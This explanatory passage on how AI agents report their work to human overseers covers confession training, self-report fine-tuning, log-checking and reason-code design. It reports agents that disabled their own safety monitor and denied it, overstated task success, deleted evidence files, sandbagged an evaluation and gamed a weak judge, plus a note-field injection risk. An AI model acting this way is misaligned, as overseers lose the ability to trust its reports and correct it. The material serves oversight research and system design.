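Readback takes time, and people skip it when they are busy. In the recordings from Kansas City, pilots and controllers used the radio 35% of the time on average, but 64% in the busiest hour. Lennertz and colleagues warn that busy frequencies discourage readbacks, so people may lose this protection when they most need it. But the habit can improve. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that pilots near airports fully read back more than 82% of messages in 2004, up from 60% in the 1996 study.

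The formula for the escalation threshold gives a rough estimate of how much the extra time for confirmation matters. If a confirmation adds one minute to a five-minute decision, and a wrong merge takes 20 minutes to undo, $R$ falls from 4 to about 3.3 and the threshold from 75% to 70%. If the repair takes 100 minutes, the threshold falls only from 95% to 94%. The extra minute matters little when mistakes are serious, but it may not be worth spending on a newsletter preference. Software can do most of the checking and contact the overseer only if something doesn't match.

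People also stop listening to messages they have heard many times. Wings, an aviation magazine, describes pilots who fly the same route several times a day and hear the altitude they expect instead of the one the controller gave. An overseer who has approved nine similar merges may likewise assume the tenth has the same limits. The confirmation should therefore highlight what has changed since the last approval, such as a new owner rule or many more accounts.

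HEM tries to detect careless approvals by their speed. In Sato's example, a manager who used to take 45 seconds over each request starts approving them in under three seconds. The controller then refuses the manager's approvals for the next 30 minutes. This might stop some careless decisions, but the approvals could also be fast because the requests are easy. If the pause begins at 19:45, the overseer can't approve anything before the 20:00 deadline for the disputed accounts, so the controller should send the request to somebody else straight away.

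## Training models to fill in reports truthfully

Readback can show that an agent has understood its instructions, but not that its account of the work is true. One of the OpenAI agents that treated routine instructions as permission removed a program's link to a safety monitor while migrating the program. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent then told the user that it had not removed the link. A fixed field for the monitor's status would not have helped if the agent had falsely entered ON.

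An agent can make a false report without lying. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its code discarded every command to create them. The agent noticed only after the user ran into the same errors and complained.

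### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train the report separately from the work. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, when a system message asks for one after the model's answer. The confession contains:

- every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones
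- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
- any uncertainties, conflicts or difficult judgement calls

For the records migration, part of a confession might look like this:

```
OBJECTIVE:  merge only accounts with an undisputed owner
RESULT:     did not comply
WHY:        merged 9 accounts although the two systems
            name different owners

OBJECTIVE:  do not contact customers
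RESULT:     fully complied
WHY:        sent no messages

UNCERTAINTIES AND CONFLICTS
The instructions do not explain how to treat joint accounts.
```

In OpenAI's examples, the verdicts use set phrases such as "fully complied", while the model words the objectives and reasons itself.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps the reward from cheating and gets another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in without losing what they gained. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time and didn't train the model on the task itself in those cases.

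OpenAI can add confessions to ordinary training tasks without building special tests of honesty, because the reward model doesn't need an answer key showing which instructions the model broke.

### Why an admission may be easier than a lie

Barak and colleagues accept that a model can fool both the judge of its answers and the judge of its confessions, but they argue that honesty is usually the easier way to score well on a confession.

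Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The model earns more by using the trick. Now it has to write a confession. Let $h$ be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. The model earns more by being honest whenever

$$h>d$$

Even if a denial works half the time, $h$ only has to be above 50%. That is plausible because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick, so the judge only has to check that line.

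OpenAI tested this by training a model against a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge missed more and more errors. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate. By the end of training, the model reported nearly all of its failures to follow the word counts.

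This result supports the argument, but word counts are a favourable case because a specific admission about them is easy to check. OpenAI's researchers also hadn't run the same training without confessions, so they couldn't rule out that the model would have become more candid anyway.

A small independent replication with Qwen3-8B also found that confessions became more honest during training. But a program scored those confessions by counting words, so the replication didn't test whether training still rewards honesty when the judge is weak. The confessions stayed honest when the prompt put moderate pressure on the model to look successful, but when the prompt instructed the model to always claim full compliance, they disclosed only about 3% of its failures.

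### How often the model confessed

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If a model misbehaves in 10 runs out of 100 and hides it in 4 of those, the figure is 4%, even though the model hid 40% of its misbehaviour.

The rate of confession when the model did misbehave is more useful to an overseer. *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, a blog post about the research, puts it at about 74% on average, so roughly a quarter of the misbehaviour went unconfessed. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, another summary, reports that the rate was at least half in 11 of 12 evaluations. It also gives combined results for five tests of hallucination, where a model makes something up:

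| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures don't account for about 5% of cases. In the rest, the model failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. False confessions are safer than false denials, but an overseer who keeps investigating faults that never happened may stop reading confessions.

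### Admissions in the wrong field

Barak and colleagues had another model sort confessions into five categories. The examples below apply the categories to an agent that has merged nine disputed accounts.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Marks an objective as failed because of the misbehaviour | "Did not comply: I merged 9 disputed accounts" |
| Admits the misbehaviour without marking a failure | "Fully complied", with the 9 merges listed under uncertainties |
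| Is unsure whether it happened | "I may have merged disputed accounts" |
| Doesn't mention it | "I finished the batch" |
| Denies it | "I merged no disputed accounts" |

Only the first is a good confession if the model misbehaved, and either of the last two is right if it didn't. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to mark an objective as failed and less likely to say it was unsure.

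An agent in the second category has told the truth, but software that counts failed objectives will record a success. Companies that rely on codes should therefore also search the free text for admissions missing from the codes.

Training seemed to make confessions worse on one evaluation, which tested sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) by telling the model that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the omission may matter more to an overseer, who would respond very differently to a deliberate error than to an accidental one. A form could include a separate field for the reason behind an error.

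### Mistakes the model hasn't noticed

When confessions failed, the model had usually misinterpreted an ambiguous instruction or hadn't detected its mistake. A model can't report an error it hasn't detected, though it can describe a trick it has used.

If the records agent picked the wrong owner because it read an outdated contract, it would honestly report that it had followed its instructions, and it would have no uncertainty to list. Confession training therefore suits fields about the agent's conduct, such as STATUS and TRIED, better than LIKELIHOOD, which still needs a calibration check against real outcomes.

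Some of these mistakes are avoidable. In the replication, telling models to number every word before confessing removed most incorrect confessions. An agent could similarly count the merged accounts again before it fills in the form, instead of relying on its earlier output.

### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a simpler method. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the honest replies to this follow-up question, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

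They then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors while always choosing the same airline, even though it was far more expensive. The original model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when there was no hidden goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. But it pursued the hidden goals as successfully as before.

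Interrogations worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question, while open questions led to more denials and refusals. This is some of the most direct evidence that a fixed set of answers can make a model's reports more truthful. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals, and Li and colleagues suspect that models are more reluctant to call themselves "harmful" than "non-compliant". If so, giving codes neutral names might lead to more honest answers.

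The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues trained the model on very hard questions that it consistently got wrong. When they taught it to call these wrong answers false, most of the improvement in honesty disappeared, apparently because the model still believed them. Much of the improvement came back when they taught it to stand by the answers instead. Developers should therefore be careful about penalising an agent for not confessing errors it couldn't have known about.

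As a side effect, the training reduced how often the model followed a system instruction over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. The hidden goals came from the prompt, so the results may not apply to goals that a model acquires during training.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids side effects on the main model by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small add-on that is switched off during the model's normal work. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a fixed reporting tool, without being asked, when they misbehave.

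### Has the training made models more honest?

Researchers who work on similar methods have questioned whether OpenAI's results show any increase in honesty. Training can correct dishonesty only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among its incorrect confessions before or after training. The trained model may just be more thorough, or more likely to mark an objective as failed. Either change would help an overseer, but it wouldn't show how the model would behave if it had a reason to lie.

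Experiments by Li and colleagues support this objection. Before training, GPT-4.1 already answered accurately about 99% of the time when asked whether an earlier answer was true. When the researchers trained it only on those replies, without training it to give false answers, it revealed no details of its hidden goals.

It is also unclear whether a special channel for confessions is necessary. *Split Personality Training* cites work at Anthropic in which training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation also improved its self-reports. But honesty training doesn't always carry over to new situations. Anthropic fine-tuned models to answer "did you lie?" and got an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

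OpenAI presented confessions as a proof of concept. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a more recent, released model, describes outside monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This makes confessions more attractive, because they worked in OpenAI's tests even when the model answered without a chain of thought.

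### Rewards that favour the milder code

A model can also learn to under-report because of how developers score its work. If the records agent earns points only for correct merges, it gets none for either an escalation or an error, so it has no reason to escalate, however unsure it is.

The same pressure affects the choice between codes. Suppose the agent loses one point for reporting a problem as SERIOUS and none for reporting it as MINOR. If staff check 5% of MINOR reports, the penalty would have to be more than 20 points to deter false ones, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. A penalty that large could push the agent to mark every doubtful case SERIOUS. It would be better to stop penalizing the SERIOUS code and score the agent on whether it chose the right code, counting both overly severe and overly mild codes as errors.

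Companies can create this pressure without training a model. A manager who compares two agents by how often they interrupt people may pick the one that hides more problems. Someone who keeps editing a prompt until the SERIOUS codes stop may also end up with an agent that hides problems.

Using confessions to train away bad behaviour is also risky. The ML Safety Newsletter points out that this favours models that behave well and confess honestly, but also models that behave badly and hide it. *Avoiding AI Deception* raises the same problem with lie detectors, which can make a model honest or teach it to evade detection. A company still has to act on a confession, but it can do so without lowering the model's reward for confessing, for example by restoring the nine accounts and clarifying the instructions.

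Developers can make the opposite mistake by rewarding good news. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to simulate an agent's environment and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge gave it higher scores, but its predictions were no more accurate.

### Checking reports against logs

Since training can't guarantee a true report, software should check as many fields as possible against records that the agent can't edit.

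| Claim in the report | Evidence to check |
|---|---|
| PAUSED | The controller's list of changes since the pause |
| 9 accounts merged | Copies of the database from before and after |
| "I compared both systems" | The log of records the agent opened |
| "I have not contacted any customers" | Logs from the email and phone systems |
| 71% likely to be right | Outcomes for a random sample of guesses |
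| REASON: CONFLICTING-RECORDS | A person's review of a sample of cases |

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a strict rule for the second row. Every change to the data must match an approved action in the log, and every approved action logged as completed must match a change in the data. If 11 accounts have changed but the log lists only 9 merges, the agent or something else has bypassed the approval process. If the log lists 9 merges but only 8 accounts have changed, one of its entries is false. The rule compares the type of change and the account, so it wouldn't detect a merge that gave the right account the wrong owner.

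Evidence of what an agent did has to come from outside the agent. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran planted code disguised as a normal software component. They noted a risk at some point in 74% of these runs, but most of the final reports didn't mention the problem, and some falsely denied that the code had run. In two runs, an agent also deleted or overwrote the file that showed the code had run. Only independent logs revealed what had happened. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) likewise relies on records of tool calls and snapshots from before and after the work, rather than the agents' own reports.

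People should also audit a random sample of reports, including ones with mild codes or no reported problem. If staff investigate only SERIOUS reports, they will miss any serious problem that the agent labeled MINOR. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of MINOR reports are false, checking 50 of them gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false report, and checking 150 gives a 95% chance.

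AI models can check many more reports than people can, but the quality of their checks varies. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a small Claude model compare agents' claims with their logs. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader judged unsupported. Yang and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors. It scored 93% on a measure that combines how many true and false reports it identifies with how often its verdicts are right. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The people who wrote the list also labelled the test reports, which may have helped the detector match their labels. Before a company relies on such a checker, it should compare the checker's verdicts with those of its own staff on a sample of reports.

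## What fixed formats leave out

Comparing reports with logs can expose a false entry, but not a problem that the form has no option for. Suppose the records agent has copied 6,000 undisputed accounts when it notices that 40 of them have since changed in the old system. Staff at a branch office still use that system and change about ten accounts an hour. The agent knows who owns these accounts and can copy them. It has permission, no rule forbids the work, and its instructions are clear. So none of the five reasons suggested earlier (do not know, cannot, may not, will not, unclear instructions) applies, yet the overseer urgently needs to know about the branch.

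### Problems nobody thought to ask about

OpenAI's confessions have this weakness too, even though the model words much of each confession itself. Barak and colleagues concede that the confessions' "rigid structure" may not bring up "unknown-unknowns". The records agent could report honestly on every instruction it received and never mention the branch office, because no instruction concerned that office.

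A chain of thought might reveal more, since the model writes down whatever helps it with the task, which could include a question about why an address has changed since the morning. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the chain of thought, the confession, or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions, because some of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model rather than whether the model had done anything wrong.

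The obvious remedy is to end the form with an open question, such as "What else could affect this job?" A monitoring system should also read the agent's reasoning and logs. Either measure could fail, because the agent may leave the branch out of its answer, and chains of thought may become harder to read as training methods change. The second risk is one reason Barak and colleagues also want confessions.

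### When no code fits

A form that requires a code can produce a false code as well as leave a problem out. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a definite answer. The table shows how often they made up a reaction in each format.

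| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 clearly detected that it had no replies to work from, because its prose answers nearly always disclosed this. Opus and Haiku have low figures in the last column because they mostly refused to fill in the form. Refusing is honest, but software expecting a completed form would probably treat the refusal as a crash. Sonnet made up a reaction even in prose, so removing the form wouldn't have helped.

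Instructions did not reliably solve the problem either. In an earlier version of the test, telling models not to guess at people's feelings cut invented reactions from 39% to 4% when they answered in prose. With required fields, the same instruction changed nothing for four of the six models Usman tried, though he ran only ten trials per model. A company that adds a required field to a working prompt could therefore stop a safeguard from working without noticing.

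For GPT-5.5, adding "insufficient evidence" to the form solved the problem completely. The open-weight models, all fairly small, rarely used it. In a stricter test of five of them, software blocked any output that didn't fit the form but still allowed "insufficient evidence". In 203 trials, the models never used it for the public mood, the main themes or a typical reply. They used it 12 times for how controversial the post was, typically after inventing the other answers.

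Larger models can make a similar mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from each of 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions and told models to reply ABSTAIN if no option was valid. Models lost a point for choosing a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. GPT-5 still chose a wrong answer 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time. Not knowing the answers explains little of this, because the rates were still 10.2% and 19.4% on questions that each model had answered correctly in every earlier run.

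The wording of the instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. On questions it had reliably solved before, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong answer 31% of the time when the instructions mentioned only the penalty, and 9% of the time when they also said there might be no valid option. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference for most models.

Models have particular trouble when the wrong choices are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where the only correct choice was "none of the above". The models picked it 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset. They picked it only 7% to 37% of the time on European Court of Human Rights cases that kept their own wrong choices. This is a problem for reason codes, because a well-designed list will have a plausible code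 for most situations. CONFLICTING-RECORDS, for example, looks nearly right for the branch office problem, since the two systems do now differ.

A forced choice can also look much more certain than it is. To keep a model to a list, software can use constrained decoding, which blocks everything off the list and scales up the probabilities of what remains. For a single choice,

$$P_C(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Z}$$

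where $P(y)$ is the probability the model originally gave to code $y$, and $Z$ is the total it gave to all the codes on the list. Since $Z$ is at most 1, the restriction can never make a listed code less likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a version of this for longer answers and conclude that constraints don't hurt accuracy if the right answer is allowed. They point out that this can fail if the constraint excludes the right answer.

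Suppose the agent, if it could write anything, would have a 70% chance of writing "a branch is still using the old system", a 25% chance of writing CONFLICTING-RECORDS and a 5% chance of writing one of the other codes. If it can only use the codes, the chance of CONFLICTING-RECORDS rises to 25/30, or 83%. A company that treated this figure as the agent's confidence would think the agent was fairly sure and would not learn about the branch.

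### How formats affect reasoning

Fixed formats might also make a model worse at the task itself. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started much of this debate by comparing free text with formats such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in free text and 49% in a set JSON layout. Scores on classification tasks often held up or improved. Gemini 1.5 Flash got better at choosing among 49 diagnoses, perhaps because the format kept it to valid answers. Choosing a reason code is more like classification than like solving a maths problem.

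Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON replies always gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. When models answered in prose first and then converted the answer to the required format, they did almost as well as with prose alone.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair. He works for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, so he had an interest in the result. The prompts for the two conditions differed, and one JSON prompt mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. When he reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). A separate re-analysis, *Structured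 outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), agreed that the original study had major flaws but still concluded that structured output can hurt performance.

Newer experiments measure the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with software. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats. Among the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy when a format was requested but not enforced.

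Asking for a fixed format seems to do harm by changing how much reasoning the model writes down. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-text answers, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most.

GPT-5.4 nano was the one exception among the newer models. When software forced it to use XML, another format with named fields, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. It had no such trouble with JSON, so a team should test the exact format it plans to use.

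Nguyen and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, giving 11 open-weight models the same prompt and the same required format, with and without enforcement. Answers were as good or better with enforcement. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, such as a three-letter answer to a question that needs four letters.

Very small models may be different. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48% when software enforced the layout. Every entry had a valid format in both cases. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

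These studies disagree about enforcement, but they mostly support letting the model reason first and fill in the form last. Lee and colleagues found that answering freely and then reformatting in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with direct formatting, and made it worse in only two. Letting the model think privately before a formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Reformatting in a second step roughly doubles the text the model has to generate. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation, in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger symbol and software then enforces the format for the rest of the reply.

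The records agent should therefore write its explanation before it picks a code. Software can then reorder the fields to put the decision and deadline at the top, where the overseer needs them.

The agent should also explain itself in ordinary prose, outside the form. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote worse when they had to produce LaTeX, a format for typesetting documents, even when the researchers removed the formatting marks before judging the text. Reformatting in a second step recovered only part of the lost quality for some models.

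There is little evidence on the strongest current models. Most of these experiments used small or older models, and the newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested were mainly cheap versions. Since even those performed well with JSON, a company using a leading model probably faces more risk from a vocabulary that lacks a needed code than from the format's effect on reasoning.

### Expressing doubt as people do

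A code can fit the situation and still leave out useful information. Suppose the agent reports "70%, evidence limited" for two accounts. It has nothing left to check on the first, but one phone call to a retired bookkeeper would settle the second. A colleague would probably mention the bookkeeper without being asked.

Ulmer and colleagues want machines to express doubt more as people do, partly because people adapt what they say to the listener and can explain why they are unsure. People also tend to be consistent, so a listener can learn what a particular person means by "probably". And they can be vague on purpose when nobody could work out a reliable probability. Ulmer and colleagues think people will treat chatbots as somewhat human anyway, and they want to limit the harm this does, not to make machines seem more human.

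This argument is stronger for casual users than for overseers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a film has never seen a likelihood scale and won't study one. An overseer reads hundreds of reports, perhaps from several agents, and can learn five terms in an afternoon. Overseers' decisions also affect other people. Ulmer and colleagues themselves note that speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tend to prefer numbers, and that in medicine the preference grows with the stakes.

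Some human habits would make reports worse. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, and they hedge to avoid blame. An agent that copied them might sound less sure about the same account when reporting to the records manager than to a technician. Models may already do something like this. Ulmer and colleagues asked six models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The way the models expressed doubt, and how well it matched their accuracy, changed a lot with the role.

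The MARC draft takes nearly the opposite position, with c4tz recommending short, consistent disclosures and advising against relying on long explanations to convey uncertainty. The draft also discourages statements like "I feel unsure" when the system could report that the request is ambiguous or that evidence is missing. This is good advice for the code, but if the company applied it to the whole message, the overseer might never learn about the bookkeeper.

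Fixed terms can provide the consistency that Ulmer and colleagues want, and a required explanation can provide the reasons. Adapting to each listener is harder with a shared vocabulary, because the agent can't use "likely" differently with each overseer. It could still vary how much background it gives, such as a paragraph about the 2024 purchase for a new overseer and a sentence for an experienced one.

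### Four ways to report the branch office

The choice of design makes a real difference to the 40 outdated accounts.

If the agent could use only codes, it would probably report CONFLICTING-RECORDS, 40 accounts, PAUSED. The overseer would reasonably ask staff to check who owns each account. At five minutes per account, the check would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the branch would change about 33 more accounts in that time. The staff would find nothing wrong with the owners, and the overseer might start to doubt the agent's reports.

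With prose only, the agent could write: "A branch is still changing accounts in the old system. 40 of my copies are out of date, with about ten more every hour. Can someone ask the branch to stop?" This is the best message for an overseer who reads it promptly. But the agent might instead write that "a few accounts may need another look". Without a code, neither version would move up the queue, and the company couldn't easily count how often such things happen.

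Requiring both a code and an explanation is safer. Software would still use the code CONFLICTING-RECORDS to send the report to the people who check owners, but one of them would probably read the explanation and call the branch. That might take half an hour instead of an afternoon, though the monthly figures would still show 40 ownership disputes that never existed.

The last design adds a code, OTHER, which always sends the explanation to a person who can decide what to do:

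```
TYPE:            ESCALATION
REASON:          OTHER
NEAREST CODE:    CONFLICTING-RECORDS
WHY IT IS WRONG: both systems list the same owners
ITEMS AFFECTED:  40 accounts, about 10 more each hour
STATUS:          PAUSED

A branch office is still changing accounts in the old system,
so some of my copies are out of date. I can copy them again,
but new changes will keep appearing until the branch stops.
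Can someone ask the branch to switch to the new system?
```

The reviewer calls the branch, and the agent copies the 40 accounts again. The "nearest code" field requires the agent to explain why it rejected the obvious choice, which should discourage it from using OTHER for convenience. The field also helps the reviewer find the right person.

The OTHER code adds review work. If the agent sends 500 reports a week and 2% of them use the code, someone has ten more messages to review, which takes about 50 minutes at five minutes each. That seems worthwhile for hearing about problems nobody foresaw. If the figure rises to 20%, the reviewer will spend more than eight hours a week on these messages and may start to skim.

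The greater danger is that the agent won't use OTHER when it should, as the experiments with plausible wrong choices suggest. The instructions should say that sometimes no code fits, since this helped in Kim and Jung's tests. The team should also test the agent on invented problems that fit none of the codes and count how often it picks one anyway. It should repeat this test for each kind of work, because Usman found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up a crowd's reaction 90% of the time when the form required one, but never made up what a customer had said in a phone call. As with the SERIOUS code, the company shouldn't penalise the agent for using OTHER.

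On this evidence, the best design requires both a code, chosen from a list that includes OTHER, and an explanation. For minor problems, the explanation can be one sentence.

### When the code and the text disagree

Asking for both a code and an explanation creates a new problem, because they can contradict each other. In a second experiment, Usman gave GPT-5.5 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The form required a code for the customer's mood and a typical quotation. The model made up a mood, such as "frustrated", in all 20 trials. It never made up a quotation, and instead wrote that none was available. It probably disclosed the missing information only in the quotation field because it could write a disclaimer there, but had to choose the mood from a list.

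The confessions in which the model admitted misbehaviour but didn't mark an objective as failed had the same fault. But the text isn't always more reliable than the label, because an agent can correctly mark a problem SERIOUS but play it down in the text.

Simple rules can catch some contradictions. In MARC, for example, a record with the action ESCALATE should list a human as the best source of help. But such rules only compare codes with each other and can't check them against the explanation. A company could do that by giving a second model only the text, asking it to choose the codes, and flagging any differences. The second model also needs an OTHER code, or it will have to pick a listed code even when none fits.

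Where a log can settle the matter, as it can for PAUSED, the log should govern. For everything else, the more cautious version should govern until a person has looked:

| Code | Text | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| MINOR | "This may delete the last copy" | Holds the work and treats it as critical |
| SAFETY | "It is fine to carry on" | Keeps all changes stopped |
| CONFLICTING-RECORDS | "Both systems list the same owner" | Sends the report to the reviewer for OTHER |

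Free text should therefore be able to stop work but never restart it. This also gives some protection against attackers. A customer could write "the manager has approved this change" in the notes on an account, and the agent might copy the sentence into its explanation. If text could override a pause, anyone who can edit those notes might be able to restart the work.

Once a person has settled the contradiction, they should correct the code so that the error doesn't stay in the company's figures. They should also keep the original code beside the corrected one, so that people can find out how often the agent's codes and explanations disagree.

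## Testing and revising the vocabulary with its readers

A tally of corrected codes measures how well the agent uses the vocabulary, but overseers could still misread or ignore correct codes. To find out whether the terms help, the company has to watch people make decisions with them.

### How people read an AI's stated doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to its answer. With ordinary explanations, their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about mistakes that the explanations hardly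 conveyed to readers.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by long reasons, short reasons or none. Participants' confidence followed the wording, as it should. But it also rose with length, even though the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements without reasons, which had a median length of nine words. Adding prose to a code may therefore lead readers to trust a report more than they should.

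Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's probability. With these responses, participants were better at judging whether the model's answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An overseer who learns that the agent is unsure but can't open the archive is in much the same position. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are long out of date, but people probably still tend to trust longer explanations.

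First-person hedges can affect readers much more than their writers intend. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

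All these figures are multiples of 4%, so each phrase probably had about 25 responses, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 52%. If a model is right 40% of the time when it writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's", nearly everyone will discard its right answers along with its wrong ones. That may be fine if they then check the answer properly, but wasteful if they guess. A test of a vocabulary therefore has to record what people do after reading a term, as well as what they think it means.

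### Nine useful alerts out of 58

Even readers who understand every term may stop paying attention if most reports don't matter. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and 10 of them need a person. It flags 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The overseer gets 9 useful alerts and about 49 useless ones, so only about 15% of the alerts matter. At five minutes each, the useless ones take about four hours to review.

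More generally, if $n$ of $N$ actions need a person, and the agent flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of alerts that matter}=\frac{sn}{sn+f(N-n)}$$

The table shows how this share changes.

| Actions needing a person, out of 1,000 | Share of those flagged | Share of the rest flagged | Alerts | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 58 | 15% |
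| 10 | 99% | 5% | 59 | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 51 | 2% |

Catching nearly every real problem hardly improves the share of alerts worth reading, while cutting false flags to 1% raises it to about half. In the last row, the agent's improvement makes its alerts almost worthless, because only one action in 1,000 now needs a person but the agent still flags 5% of the rest. If it raised false alarms as often as Serdar and Mertayak's gatekeeper models did, the overseer would get about 278 useless alerts a day.

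A more sensitive system can work worse than a less sensitive one if its alerts tire the overseer. Suppose that with 58 alerts a day, an overseer properly handles only 60% of the real ones, or about 5 of the 9. A stricter system flags 8 of the 10 problems and 1% of the rest, which makes about 18 alerts. If the overseer now properly handles 90% of the real ones, that is about 7 of the 8. The 60% and 90% are guesses, and a company would have to measure its own rates.

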